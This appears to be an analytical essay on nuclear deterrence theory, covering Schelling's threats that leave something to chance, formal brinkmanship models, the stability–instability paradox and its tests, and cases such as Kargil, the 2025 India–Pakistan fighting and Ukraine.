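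He had a practical reason for preferring to threaten a risk of war rather than certain war. The Soviet leaders might misjudge American intentions, or an ally of theirs might start something they couldn't stop. If the United States had threatened certain war, it would then have to start one or lose its credibility. If it had threatened a one-in-twenty chance of war, it could carry out the threat and still have a nineteen-in-twenty chance of escaping disaster. The drawback is that the Soviet Union would have the same chance.

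By the same reasoning, Schelling suggested that the losing side in a limited war, at least, might want to keep the risk of general war moderate but above zero, even though most people would say the overriding aim is to keep the war limited. It couldn't do this by announcing that the risk had risen from 2% yesterday to 7% today. It would have to do something that made the war harder to control, such as bringing in new weapons or widening the area of fighting.

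He believed that the American landing in Lebanon in 1958 had succeeded because it was risky. He also thought fear of a larger war might help explain why China and the Soviet Union had held back over Quemoy, a Nationalist-held island just off the Chinese coast. Both readings are plausible, but neither shows how large the risk was or how large the Communist governments thought it was.

### How much risk to threaten

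The driver wants to go fast enough to frighten the hitchhiker but no faster. Schelling worked out the limits with a small game. The target can comply or violate, and the threatener can respond to a violation by doing nothing or by causing a disaster. Each side's payoffs are on its own scale, with 1 for its best outcome and 0 for its second best.

| What happens | Target ends up with | Threatener ends up with |
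|---|---|---|
| Target complies | 0 | 1 |
| Target violates, nothing follows | 1 | 0 |
| Target violates, disaster follows | −X | −Y |

Let π be the probability that a violation leads to disaster. A target that violates then gets 1 with probability 1 − π and −X with probability π. It would do better to comply if this average is below zero:

(1 − π) − πX < 0, which means π > 1/(1 + X).

If the disaster would leave the target 9 worse off, the threat has to carry a risk of more than 10%. The break-even point in the running example works the same way. The target there stood to gain 10 or end up 30 worse off, so X is 3 on this scale and the break-even risk is 25%.

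There is also an upper limit, because the disaster might happen even though the target was going to comply. The car might crash while the hitchhiker is still opening the window. Schelling assumed that this accidental risk grows in proportion to π and wrote it as aπ. He compared it to a watchdog that is readier to bite passers-by the readier it is to bite burglars. If a is 0.5, a threat that carries a 10% risk after a violation also carries a 5% risk of going off by accident. Without a threat the target would violate and the threatener would get 0, so the threat is worth making only if its average result is better than that:

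(1 − aπ) − aπY > 0, which means π < 1/(a(1 + Y)).

Suppose each side would lose 9 in the disaster and a is 0.5. The lower limit is then 0.1 and the upper limit is 1/(0.5 × 10), or 0.2.

| Risk after a violation (π) | Target's average from violating | Threatener's average if the target means to comply |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.5 (so it violates) | – |
| 10% | 0 (could go either way) | +0.5 |
| 15% | −0.5 | +0.25 |
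| 20% | −1 | 0 |
| 100% | −9 | −4 |

The threatener does best with a probability just above 10%, which is barely large enough for the threat to work. A threat certain to be carried out would be a very bad choice, because the disaster might happen by accident before a target that intended to comply could do so. If *a* rises to 1, so that the disaster is as likely to happen by accident as after a violation, the upper limit falls to 10%, the same as the lower limit, and no threat is worth making.

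A threatener who carries out a threat with a 10% chance of disaster loses 0.9 on average, instead of the 9 they would lose if disaster were certain. If the disaster happens, they still lose the full 9.

The threat can still work if the disaster becomes worse for both sides, because the threatener can threaten a smaller chance of it. If X and Y both rise to 99, the usable range falls to between 1% and 2%, and the threatener's best average is still about 0.5. But if only the threatener's loss rises, from 9 to 19, no usable range remains. The limits depend on how bad the disaster is for one side compared with the other, and on how easily it happens by accident.

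The lower limit fits the driver, because the accident would happen before the hitchhiker has a chance to obey and the danger ends once he does, but it doesn't fit a dog that goes on biting people who stay out of the garden. If the target still faces a risk of aπ after complying, it has less to gain by complying, and the minimum rises to 1/(1 + X(1 − a)). With the same numbers, that is about 18%, which leaves a very thin range below 20%, so the danger has to fall sharply when the target obeys.

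The threat may also fail for reasons unrelated to its size. The target might never receive it, or might be impossible to deter, like a burglar who steals for fun. Suppose, ignoring accidents, that there is a one-in-five chance the target will commit the violation no matter what the threatener says. A threat certain to be carried out would then average 0.8 − 0.2 × 9, or −1, which is worse than making no threat. A threat with a 10% chance of being carried out would average about 0.6. Schelling noted that this calculation treats the chance of failure as fixed. If targets vary by degrees in how much they would tolerate, a smaller threat will also deter fewer of them.

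This assumes that the threatener can set π roughly where it wants. The driver can watch his speedometer, but a government sending an armoured column to Berlin may not know whether the risk of war is nearer 1% or 20%. Small risks also add up. Schelling imagined subjecting an enemy to a 1% risk of enormous disaster for every week it refused a demand. After a year of refusal, the chance that the disaster had happened would be about 41%.

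### Brinkmanship as an auction

In a real crisis both sides can raise the risk. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, models this as a contest of resolve, where a state's resolve is the greatest risk of a nuclear strike it would run in order to get its way. Suppose that winning is worth w to a state, that backing down costs it s, and that nuclear disaster costs it d. If it runs a risk r and otherwise wins, it gets w(1 − r) − dr on average. If it backs down, it gets −s. The two are equal when the risk is

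R = (w + s)/(w + d).

A state that values winning at 10, backing down at −10 and disaster at −190 has a resolve of 20/200, or 10%. The formula applies only where each side would rather give in than suffer the disaster. Otherwise a state could threaten the disaster outright.

If both governments know which of them is more resolute, there is no crisis. The less resolute one knows its rival will always go further, so it gives way at the start to avoid the danger. Crises happen when each side thinks it may be the more resolute. Each holds on, waiting for the other to quit, and gradually learns that the other is tougher than it had hoped.

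Powell compares this to an unusual auction in which states bid risk instead of money. The state willing to go further wins, but the danger both run depends on when the loser gives up. Because even a losing bid is dangerous, states stop well short of their limits. In one of his examples, each side thinks there is an even chance that the other's limit is a 10% risk or less. A state whose own limit is 10% runs a risk of only about 1.5%. Holding out longer would make its rival somewhat more likely to quit, but not by enough to justify the added danger.

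In this model, the state that cares more about the dispute will usually accept more risk, so it has an advantage even if both states could destroy each other. But Powell (1988), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, had already found that when states bargain in turns and neither knows the other's resolve, the more resolute one may lose, and greater resolve can make a state less likely to prevail. Schram and Kenkel (2024) add that a highly resolved state might choose less risky measures if its resolve also makes it readier to compete at lower levels of force.

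The best-documented case is the Cuban missile crisis. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Powell quotes, concluded from American records that leading officials believed nuclear war could come without a cold-blooded decision to start one. They accepted some risk of it and used that risk to put pressure on the Soviet Union. This is good evidence that governments practise brinkmanship, though apparently with reluctance. It is weaker evidence that brinkmanship won the crisis, because the United States also had much stronger conventional forces around Cuba.

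### Would a cheaper disaster change behaviour?

In 1986 the economist Barry Nalebuff published a result he called the neutrality of escalation. As Powell describes it, the risk that two states end up running doesn't depend on how quickly a crisis becomes dangerous, so in this model a government gains nothing by making the danger grow faster. If the danger builds twice as fast, states that would have let the risk reach 2% over ten days will stop at 2% after five.

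In Powell's model, a state is willing to run a greater risk of disaster when the disaster would do it less harm, because that harm, d, appears in the formula for resolve. The state in the example above has a resolve of 10% when d is 190. Its resolve falls to 5% if d is 390 and rises to 20% if d is 90.

The largest expected loss that the state would accept stays nearly constant: it is 19.5 for a 5% risk of losing 390, 19 for a 10% risk of losing 190, and 18 for a 20% risk of losing 90. So if disaster becomes less harmful for everyone, there may be more disasters without much change in the total harm that states are prepared to risk. This is a rough guide at best, since the formula gives the most a state would risk, not what it would actually risk in a particular crisis.

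If a disaster would do less harm than before to only one side, that side gains bargaining power. Powell applied this reasoning to the missile defence system that President George W. Bush ordered in December 2002. A system that might stop some warheads would reduce what the United States expected to lose if a crisis with a small nuclear state led to a nuclear attack. The United States would therefore press harder, and the other state would be more likely to back down. But Powell concluded that unless the defences were extremely good, they would probably increase the chance of a nuclear weapon striking the United States. This argument holds even if the government judges the technology accurately, because having less to lose is enough to make it take more risks.

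In another model, from *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström 2019), raising the cost of conflict can make conflict either more or less likely. A moderate increase makes a defender readier to offer concessions, which tempts others to challenge it. Once the cost is high enough, it deters the challengers too.

### Do leaders ever really lose control?

In a 1985 article, Powell raised an apparently fatal objection to threats that leave the outcome partly to chance. Someone has to give the order to launch nuclear weapons. If leaders are rational and in control of their forces, they won't give it, however tense things become, and then "there is nothing to be left to chance". This holds even if two planes collide or a missile goes off by mistake, because a leader still has to decide whether to answer with a nuclear attack.

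Pauly and McDermott, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), agree that leaders almost always keep the final choice. They think brinkmanship works anyway, because nobody can be sure what a frightened or humiliated person will choose. Schelling described two climbers roped together on a slope, either of whom might slip and drag the other down. Pauly and McDermott replace the slope with a series of ledges. A climber who slips lands on the next ledge, perhaps hurt, and can still decide whether to climb back up or go further down, so the danger comes from not knowing how she'll react.

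On their account, accidents create occasions for bad decisions. During the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the American fighters that took off to meet it carried nuclear-tipped missiles because standard alert procedures called for them. Leaders may also panic, act in anger, or respond to a false alarm. The radars that the United States hastily turned to face south during the crisis were apt to produce false alarms. Leaders may also lose control of their subordinates. Soviet forces shot down a U-2 over Cuba without Moscow's permission, and a commander with authority to fire nuclear weapons might use them when his government wouldn't.

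This answer to the objection is convincing, because even a small chance that someone will lose their temper can deter, just as a small chance that a leader is vengeful can. But it makes brinkmanship look harder to control. The driver knows roughly what pressing the accelerator does, whereas no government can measure how close a foreign leader is to panic, or how close its own leader is.

Pauly and McDermott describe two biases that make matters worse. People at the top of an organisation tend to overestimate how much control they have over events. A leader who thinks he has a crisis under control will see little danger in it, so the danger won't do much to restrain him. Leaders also tend to see their opponents as more united and disciplined than they are, so they may mistake a local commander's blunder for a deliberate attack. The shared risk can therefore grow without frightening either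 leader enough to stop.

### When the risk works against the threatener

Even a risk that both sides understand may weaken deterrence, because it frightens the threatener as well as the target. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram 2025) studies a defender that builds up conventional forces to protect something a challenger wants. For deterrence to work, the defender must be willing to fight if challenged, and the challenger must expect a fight to leave it worse off than doing nothing. Nuclear risk makes the challenger easier to deter but the defender less willing to fight.

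Suppose that without nuclear weapons, the defender would fight if it had at least an even chance of winning, and that an even chance would also be just enough to deter the challenger. If a nuclear risk then doubles what each side expects to lose per day of fighting, Schram's formulas imply that a 25% chance of the defender winning would be enough to deter a challenger that expected it to fight. But the defender would fight only if its chance were at least 75%. The challenger knows this, so the defender needs stronger conventional forces than before to deter it.

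Which effect matters more depends on what is at stake. When both sides care a great deal, as they did about West Germany, the defender is probably already willing to fight, and Schram expects nuclear risk to help the defender. When neither side cares very much, the added risk may make the defender give up. This fits the earlier doubt about nuclear threats over minor pieces of an ally's territory, and suggests that leaving something to chance reduces the credibility problem without eliminating it.

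Schram also finds that nuclear risk can make wars more violent. The longer a war lasts, the more chances there are for it to turn nuclear, so a state may attack harder to finish quickly. He thinks this helps explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 so decisively despite the possibility of Western intervention. Soviet leaders had other reasons to hurry, including the danger that the revolt would spread, so the case only illustrates the argument. The model also leaves out the possibility that a larger opening attack would be more likely to start a nuclear war, which could reverse the result.

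Strategists still rely on Schelling's idea. The US Army strategist Seibt applies it to Taiwan in War Room, the online journal of the US Army War College. China's forces are improving, and people increasingly doubt that the United States is able and willing to defend the island. Seibt argues that China might still be deterred, because a war could draw in Japan and South Korea, or go nuclear, without anyone intending it. Even a low probability of nuclear war might be enough to deter Beijing from a fight it expected to win locally.

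Seibt calls this a "deeply unsatisfying and ultimately unsustainable strategy", because it depends on what a few Chinese leaders believe. If they are confident that they can control escalation, or that they can win quickly, the risk won't deter them. They might also use the same strategy themselves and threaten the American homeland to make Washington back down. If Schram is right about long wars, leaders who do fear losing control might respond by planning a faster and heavier attack.

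## The stability–instability paradox

Schelling's shared risk deters a small attack only if both sides believe that the attack could get out of hand. In the 1950s, some strategists worried that nobody would believe this. If both superpowers were too frightened to start a nuclear war, the Soviet Union might decide that it could safely fight a small war. The British military writer Basil Liddell Hart argued in 1954 that the hydrogen bomb made limited war and local aggression more likely to the extent that it made full-scale war less likely.

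The American political scientist Glenn Snyder gave the idea its best-known statement in 1965, and later writers named it the stability–instability paradox. The claim is that stable deterrence of all-out nuclear war makes smaller conflicts more likely. It goes like this:

1. Each side has nuclear forces that could survive a surprise attack and hit back.
2. Neither side would therefore start a nuclear war, and each knows this about the other.
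3. So neither side fears that a small fight will become a nuclear war.
4. A state thinking of starting a small fight then has to weigh only what it might win or lose locally, and if the local odds look good, it may attack.

The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier example of massive retaliation. If safer missiles and better communications cut the chance that seizing territory will lead to nuclear war from 1% to 0.1%, a state that the higher risk deterred may now attack.

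Snyder was less sure about this than many who cite him. In Arms Control Wonk's *The Stability-Instability Paradox* (2010), Michael Krepon, an arms control specialist, reports that Snyder's original chapter described the claim as a point "often made in the strategic literature" and then added that "one could argue precisely the opposite".

### Where the paradox and Schelling disagree

Robert Jervis, in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), explained why small fights might stay frightening even when neither side wants a big one. A limited use of force could unintentionally lead to all-out war in several ways, and the destruction could be over in days or hours. In a long conventional war, damage builds up slowly, so a government that finds it unbearable can ask for terms, but nuclear-armed governments can't count on that time. Jervis concluded that a state with the stronger local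 army couldn't confidently use it to push a rival out of a place the rival cared about.

The disagreement is about whether a small fight can turn into a nuclear war even though neither side would choose one. The paradox requires leaders to be able to control escalation, or at least to think they can, whereas Schelling's threats that leave something to chance work only if leaders can't fully control it and know this. If both governments can always stop in time, a small fight is safe and the shared risk of escalation deters nobody. Otherwise, a small fight is dangerous however well each side has protected its missiles.

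"Stability" can mean that neither side would gain by striking first with nuclear weapons, or that a conventional war is unlikely to turn nuclear. *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, notes that the term notoriously lacks a common definition. Two states with submarines that nobody can find are stable in the first sense, because a first strike would be pointless, but they could still end up in a nuclear war after a false alarm or an unauthorised launch.

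Schelling wanted both stability and danger. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* contrasts two things he wrote at about the same time. In a book with Morton Halperin, he argued for arms control and for forces that would leave neither side tempted to strike first. But in a 1961 memo that President Kennedy read during the Berlin crisis, he suggested that if the United States used nuclear weapons, it should do so to "pose a higher level of risk to the enemy", not to win the battle. The defence official Paul Nitze objected that if the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six, and the Americans twelve, until somebody decided to launch a full first strike.

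These positions aren't strictly contradictory, since a government can make a deliberate first strike pointless while leaving some danger of an accident, but it can't maximize both. *Just Like Yesterday*, a review of four books on nuclear competition, adds that war becomes more likely if both sides take risks at once, which is hard to reconcile with the hope that nuclear weapons keep the peace.

Leaders' beliefs about escalation probably matter more than the facts about it. Jervis cites Alexander George and Richard Smoke, who studied cases in which deterrence failed. They found that states that challenged a deterrent threat nearly always believed they could calculate the risks and control the unacceptable ones. This finding supports Jervis's argument, because it suggests that leaders who doubt their control hold back. It also supports the paradox, because the overconfident leaders whom Pauly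 and McDermott describe will behave as though small wars were safe.

### Escalation by choice

Kroenig and Trager (2015), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, modeled the paradox as a game in which nuclear war happens only if a state chooses it. Either of two states can start a conventional war, and if one does, each then decides whether to launch a nuclear first strike.

Suppose the two states are dividing something worth 1. The dissatisfied state has 0.4 of it and would expect 0.5 from a conventional war after losses, so it would like to fight. Suppose a nuclear first strike would have a 60% chance of success, and failure would mean a loss of 5. A strike would give it 0.6 − 0.4 × 5, or −1.4 on average, so it would much rather keep the war conventional. If its rival has the same preference, the dissatisfied state attacks.

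If the first strike would instead succeed 95% of the time, its average result is 0.95 − 0.05 × 5, or 0.7, which is better than the 0.5 from conventional fighting. The rival can work this out, and would rather launch its own missiles than lose them on the ground. Both states therefore expect any conventional war to become nuclear immediately. This nuclear instability deters the dissatisfied state from starting one, so it settles for 0.4.

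The game allows a nuclear strike only after a conventional war has begun, so it leaves out an obvious drawback of an unstable balance, that one side might be tempted to strike in peacetime. Kroenig and Trager also acknowledged that the paradox can reverse if nuclear war comes by chance instead of by choice. A state with a strong army may hold back because it fears an accident, and a weaker state that expects this may become bolder. Kroenig and Trager thought such cases would be exceptions.

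### Escalation by chance: Powell on power and risk

Military strength plays almost no part in the usual accounts of brinkmanship, including Powell's earlier comparison with an auction. Powell added it in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015). In his model, the challenger chooses how much force to use. More force gives it a better chance of winning the local fight, but also makes the fight more likely to end in nuclear war. The defender can then raise that risk further. The challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute of the two.

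*Threading the Needle* (2025) calls this trade-off between power and risk a dilemma, because the actions that put pressure on an opponent are also the dangerous ones. A simplified example, which leaves out the defender's reply, shows how it affects the size of an attack. Winning is worth 10 to the challenger, losing 0, and nuclear war −190. If there is no nuclear war, a small force wins 40% of the time and a large force 80%. The large force is always ten times as likely as the small one to cause a nuclear war.

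| Nuclear balance | Risk of nuclear war (small / large force) | Average with small force | Average with large force | What the challenger does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.1% / 1% | +3.8 | +6.0 | Attacks with a large force |
| Less stable | 0.5% / 5% | +3.0 | −1.9 | Attacks with a small force |
| Very unstable | 3% / 30% | −1.8 | −51.4 | Stays at home |

Powell found that a less stable balance, meaning a sharper trade-off between power and risk, makes high-level conflict less likely and low-level conflict more likely. In the example, a small attack replaces the large one.

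Powell presents the result as a formal version of the paradox, but it doesn't match the usual slogan that more nuclear stability means more small wars. In his model, more stability means bigger conventional wars and fewer small ones. The mismatch is partly about what counts as small. Cold War strategists saw a Soviet invasion of West Germany as a conflict below the nuclear level, and they feared that a stable nuclear balance would allow it. Powell would agree with them about the invasion, but he distinguishes it from a border raid, which a state might choose precisely because an invasion is too dangerous.

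In the last row of the table, even a raid carries a serious risk of nuclear war, so the challenger doesn't attempt one. Whether extra nuclear danger produces more small fights or fewer therefore depends on how much danger there was to begin with, and both versions of the paradox can be right in different places.

Powell's result depends on the assumption that more force always means more danger. Schram drops that assumption. In his model, longer wars are riskier, and wars between evenly matched armies are the most dangerous. A state that sends an overwhelming force may therefore reduce the danger, and the restraint Powell expects wouldn't appear. Schram still finds that more nuclear risk means fewer wars overall, though partly because defenders more often let the challenger have what it wants.

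### Counting disputes

Kroenig and Trager also tested the paradox on every pair of nuclear-armed states from 1950 to 1992, counting each pair in each year as one observation, for a total of 624. They classed a pair as stable if each state could deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland by missile, bomber or submarine, and as unstable if one of them couldn't. They then checked whether the two had a militarised dispute that year, a category that runs from threats and shows of force to war.

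Disputes occurred in 32 of 306 observations of stable pairs (10%) and 14 of 318 observations of unstable pairs (4%). Kroenig and Trager then controlled for the distance between the capitals, the balance of overall capabilities, trade, how democratic the less democratic state was, and the time since the last dispute. With those controls, a change from an unstable balance to a stable one was associated with a 952% increase in the probability of a dispute.

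That percentage describes a small absolute change. For a pair that is average in every other respect, the estimated annual probability of a dispute rises from 0.05% if the pair is unstable to 0.5% if it is stable, or from about one dispute every 2,000 years to one every 200. Both estimates are very uncertain, and their 95% ranges overlap a great deal, running from practically zero to 0.4% for an unstable pair and from practically zero to 3.4% for a stable one. The uncorrected comparison, in which stable pairs had disputes a little more than twice as often, gives a better sense of the scale.

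The evidence for the direction of the effect is stronger. The direction stayed the same when Kroenig and Trager also counted a pair as unstable if one side had at least 75% of the warheads, when they used a graded index of stability, and when they removed the main nuclear rivals, such as the United States and the Soviet Union, from the sample.

Cause and effect might still run the other way, since states that quarrel often have more reason to build secure nuclear forces. Kroenig and Trager tried to allow for this by estimating how likely each pair of states was to become stable, which reduced the rise in disputes to roughly 400%. But they based that likelihood only on the two states' overall capabilities, which are a poor guide to how badly their governments get on.

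Individual cases can also differ greatly from the average. In 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their common border, one of the few times in those years that soldiers of two nuclear powers shot at each other. By Kroenig and Trager's coding, China couldn't reach the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons until 1975, so the fighting happened under an unstable balance, where the paradox would predict the least fighting.

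Robert Rauchhaus reported in 2009 that two nuclear-armed states were much less likely than other pairs of states to fight a war but more likely to have lower-level disputes, as the paradox predicts. In 2015, Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller found neither effect in data from 1945 to 2000. They wrote that nuclear pairs "do not appear to behave differently to nonnuclear dyads" (a dyad is a pair of states), as quoted in E-International Relations' *Ignore the Paradox*.

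They disagree partly because there are almost no cases to count. Between 1945 and 2000, the only clear case of a war between two nuclear-armed states was Kargil. With one war or none in the data, the results depend heavily on how a statistical method handles rare events. As Bell and Miller pointed out, the earlier results implied that nuclear pairs were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war, a figure that a few decades of history can't support.

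The disagreement about smaller disputes is harder to resolve, because states with nuclear weapons are unusual in other ways. Most are great powers or have a bitter enemy nearby, and they might have quarrelled just as often without the weapons. Estimates of the weapons' effect therefore depend on how well researchers account for these differences.

Snyder's argument concerns the effect of having *secure* nuclear weapons, but Rauchhaus's study and Bell and Miller's tested the effect of having any nuclear weapons. Kroenig and Trager's study is therefore the closest test. It gives the paradox some support, but the evidence is limited because the study covers only 46 disputes, many of them involving the same few governments.

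### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The following year Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between the two countries, and occupied mountain positions near Kargil. They took a strip 8 to 12 kilometres deep along a 150-kilometre front. This led to the first war between the two countries in 28 years. The fighting lasted about eight weeks and caused more than 1,000 battle deaths. India fought to retake the territory but didn't send its army across the line. A committee that the Indian government set up afterwards thought the tests had left room for conventional war up to some threshold, and that Pakistan had exploited this.

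Almost every scholar who wrote about Kargil blamed the stability–instability paradox, but Kapur (2005) pointed out in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* that they didn't agree on what it was. Some, like Kenneth Waltz, thought small wars had become possible because large ones had become impossible. Others, like Šumit Ganguly, thought the fear of nuclear escalation made small wars possible. These explanations are opposites, since the first requires the risk of escalation to be tiny and the second requires it to be substantial.

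Kapur decided between them by asking which side had the weaker army. In Cold War Europe, Western governments believed that their side did. In 1955 NATO had fewer than 25 effective divisions, against roughly 30 Soviet divisions in Eastern Europe and another 60 to 70 in the western Soviet Union. Later analysts doubted that the Soviet advantage was so large. NATO relied on the danger of nuclear war to make up the difference, so the Soviet Union would have been freer to attack if that danger had faded.

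In South Asia, the weaker state, Pakistan, wanted to change the border. It had about half as many active troops and combat aircraft as India. Pakistan could probably have held off India for the first few weeks of a war, but after six weeks India could have had about 28 divisions in the field against Pakistan's 21, and India would probably have won a war lasting several months. If there had really been no risk of nuclear escalation, India could have answered the Kargil incursion with a full-scale invasion, which would have given Pakistan a strong reason not to try to change the border by force.

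Kapur concluded that Pakistan was bold because the nuclear balance was *not* stable. A limited incursion was unlikely to start a nuclear war, but a large Indian counterattack might have started one, and that danger protected Pakistan while it fought on a small scale. The danger also attracted foreign mediators, and Pakistan hoped to get a better settlement through them than it could win alone. Kapur accepted that Pakistan wouldn't have risked even a small incursion if it had been likely to start a nuclear war.

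This is the better explanation of Kargil because it accounts for India's restraint as well as Pakistan's boldness. It also fits Powell's model, in which a sharp trade-off between power and risk leads to small attacks instead of large ones. Still, India also had diplomatic reasons to stay on its own side of the Line of Control, so fear of nuclear war may explain only part of its restraint.

The fighting of May 2025 is harder to explain with Kapur's account. On 22 April, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May, India fired missiles at targets in both Pakistan itself and Pakistan-held Kashmir. The two countries attacked each other with drones, missiles and artillery, and struck at each other's air bases, until a ceasefire on 10 May.

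In 2005, Kapur could describe India as refusing to answer attacks with strikes across the border. Twenty years later, the nuclear danger clearly didn't protect Pakistan from such strikes. But neither army invaded, and the fighting stopped after four days. A follower of Snyder could say that both governments felt safe enough to bomb each other because neither expected a nuclear war. A follower of Jervis could say that they stopped so soon because they couldn't rule one out. Schram would expect a short, sharp fight either way. The events fit all three explanations, and only good evidence of what the two governments feared at the time could distinguish between them.

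Krepon suggested, from the American and Soviet experience, that the worst crises tend to come in the first fifteen years of a nuclear rivalry, before the two sides have learned the unwritten rules. The 2025 fighting counts against this hopeful idea, because it came 27 years after the tests. The economist Jean Drèze responded to the fighting with an essay on the "false assurances of safety" that nuclear deterrence offers (*Strategic Thinking and the Nuclear Garden Path*, 2025). He has a point, because surviving four days of fighting is weak evidence of how dangerous they were.

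### Do we need the paradox to explain Ukraine?

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, several commentators used the paradox to explain the war, and drew opposite conclusions about the risk that it would spread. Andrew Kydd argued that nuclear stalemate had freed Russia to invade, but had also freed the West to arm Ukraine as long as Western troops stayed out of the fighting. He saw this as reason to hope that the war wouldn't spread. Emma Ashford and Joshua Shifrinson thought that states in a nuclear stalemate might be more willing to escalate with conventional weapons, which made a wider war more likely.

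*Ignore the Paradox* argues that a theory which supports both conclusions isn't much help. Nobody has specified where low-level conflict ends and high-level conflict begins. Kydd drew the line at direct fighting between nuclear powers, but Kargil, the standard example of the paradox, crossed that line. The article also reports a 2021 study by the same researchers, which compared cases from 1954 to 2010 and found that only Kargil fitted the theory. As Kapur's work shows, specialists disagree about whether the paradox explains even that case.

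On this sceptical view, two more ordinary ideas, nuclear and conventional deterrence, make the paradox unnecessary. Nuclear deterrence explains why NATO and Russia avoided fighting each other, and conventional deterrence explains how to stop Russia from going further, by raising its losses and reducing its chances of winning. The paradox is also harmful if it leads Western governments to think that nuclear weapons have made Russia bold and that the West must hold back. Conventional deterrence would suggest that a state with a weaker army than NATO's should be cautious.

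The objection about vagueness is a good one. The claim that nuclear deterrence explains events by itself is less convincing, because it explains why NATO stayed out but not why Russia invaded. If Russian leaders expected their nuclear weapons to keep NATO's armies away, and invaded partly for that reason, then something like the paradox was at work. The sceptics accept that whether this happened is the right question, and that the paradox implies Russia wouldn't have invaded if neither it nor the United States had nuclear weapons. Nobody can check whether that implication is true. Russia might well have attacked a neighbour outside NATO anyway, and the United States might well have stayed out.

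Western governments later gave Ukraine tanks, fighter aircraft and missiles that could reach into Russia, but didn't send their armies to fight. This is roughly what Kydd expected, but it is also what one would expect from cautious governments testing step by step how much they could do without provoking a nuclear power.

### The gap that costly threats leave

Nuclear retaliation would be enormously harmful to the state that carried it out, so a target will believe the threat mainly as a response to something terrible. In 1961 Snyder wrote that if the United States relied on massive retaliation alone, the Soviets probably felt they could undertake "a range of minor ventures" with impunity, despite some chance of retaliation.

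The gap appears because threats to retaliate are less credible against smaller violations. Suppose nuclear retaliation would do 4,000 units of harm to the target, which would gain 100 from a full-scale invasion and 2 from seizing a strip of borderland. If the target thinks an invasion has a 5% chance of provoking retaliation, the expected harm is 200, so it doesn't invade. If it thinks seizing the strip has a one in 10,000 chance, the expected harm is only 0.4, so it takes the land. Making the retaliation twice as destructive would raise that expected harm only to 0.8, which is still less than the gain.

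A much milder threat could protect the borderland. If the threatener can do 6 units of harm while suffering little itself, and the target thinks there is an even chance that it will, the expected harm is 3, which is more than the land is worth. American planners tried something similar with limited nuclear options, which were plans to hit a few Soviet targets and spare the rest. Sparing the rest would have given the Soviet Union a reason not to reply with everything it had, which made the option less ruinous to carry out. *Threading the Needle* makes the related argument that a state can coerce a nuclear-armed rival in a crisis if it has a limited conventional option that would work militarily without crossing the thresholds at which the state fears escalation.

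But an action that is cheap to carry out as punishment is also cheap as a first attack, and the rival may have a cheap action of its own. The paradox predicts that states which dare not attack each other on a large scale will look for hostile acts too small to provoke a large response, such as border raids, support for guerrillas and, more recently, cyber operations. Frequent minor attacks between two nuclear powers might therefore be a sign that their most expensive threats are deterring major ones. Cheaper threats might not stop the minor attacks, because each side may treat the other's punishment as a new attack that it has to answer. India presented its missile strikes of 7 May 2025 as punishment for the killings at Pahalgam, and Pakistan, which denied any part in the killings, called the strikes an act of war.

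## Whether cheaper threats make deterrence more stable

A government whose threat would be ruinous to carry out has to bluff, gamble, or convince its rival that its reputation is worth a war. It doesn't have to do any of this if the rival knows that it could carry out the threat without great sacrifice. The backward reasoning that undermines a ruinous threat then works in the government's favor, because the rival can see that the government would have little to lose by punishing a violation.

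In the earlier example, the threatener would gain 5 by punishing, and the target knew only that punishing would cost the threatener between 0 and 50. Credibility was 10%, and the threat failed. Suppose new weapons cut the highest possible cost to 6. The cost is now below 5 in five cases out of six, so credibility rises to 83% and the expected harm to 33, well above the target's gain of 10. The target complies, although the punishment is no harsher.

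The target of a cheap threat is also less likely to make a mistake. If the threat is expensive, some of the target's advisers might put the chance of punishment at 10% and others at 60%. The break-even point in the example is 25%, so they would disagree about whether to attack, and those with the low estimate might prevail. If the threat is so cheap that every adviser puts the chance above 80%, they should all advise against attacking, even if their estimates differ. Wars that start because one government misjudged another's resolve should then become rarer.

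The argument that cheaper threats make deterrence more stable is good as long as the threats get cheaper for the threatener without getting much milder for the target. Some strategists think that small nuclear weapons and armed drones make this possible.

### Smaller nuclear weapons

American governments have looked for less ruinous ways to use nuclear weapons since the 1950s. According to Colby's *The Need for Limited Nuclear Options*, interest began tentatively under Eisenhower, peaked early in the Kennedy administration, and came to fruition under the presidents from Nixon to Reagan. NATO adopted a policy called flexible response in 1967. The alliance would meet an attack with conventional forces if it could, turn to a limited number of nuclear weapons if it couldn't, and keep all-out nuclear war as the last resort.

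The growth of China's arsenal has revived the idea. *The Lost Logic of Limited Nuclear Options*, from the Alexander Hamilton Society, argues that the United States can no longer expect to limit the damage from a Chinese nuclear reprisal, so it can't credibly threaten a large nuclear attack in defence of its allies and needs an alternative to "a strategy of suicide or surrender".

Accuracy makes small weapons useful against military targets. The distance at which a bomb destroys a given target grows with the cube root of its explosive power, or yield, so a missile that lands twice as close to its target needs only an eighth of the yield, and one that lands ten times as close needs a thousandth. A bomb that explodes high enough for its fireball to miss the ground produces little local fallout. Sagan, in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, contrasts a Cold War submarine missile, which could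 miss by enough to kill many thousands of civilians, with a current American bomb whose yield can be turned down to a small fraction of the Hiroshima bomb's.

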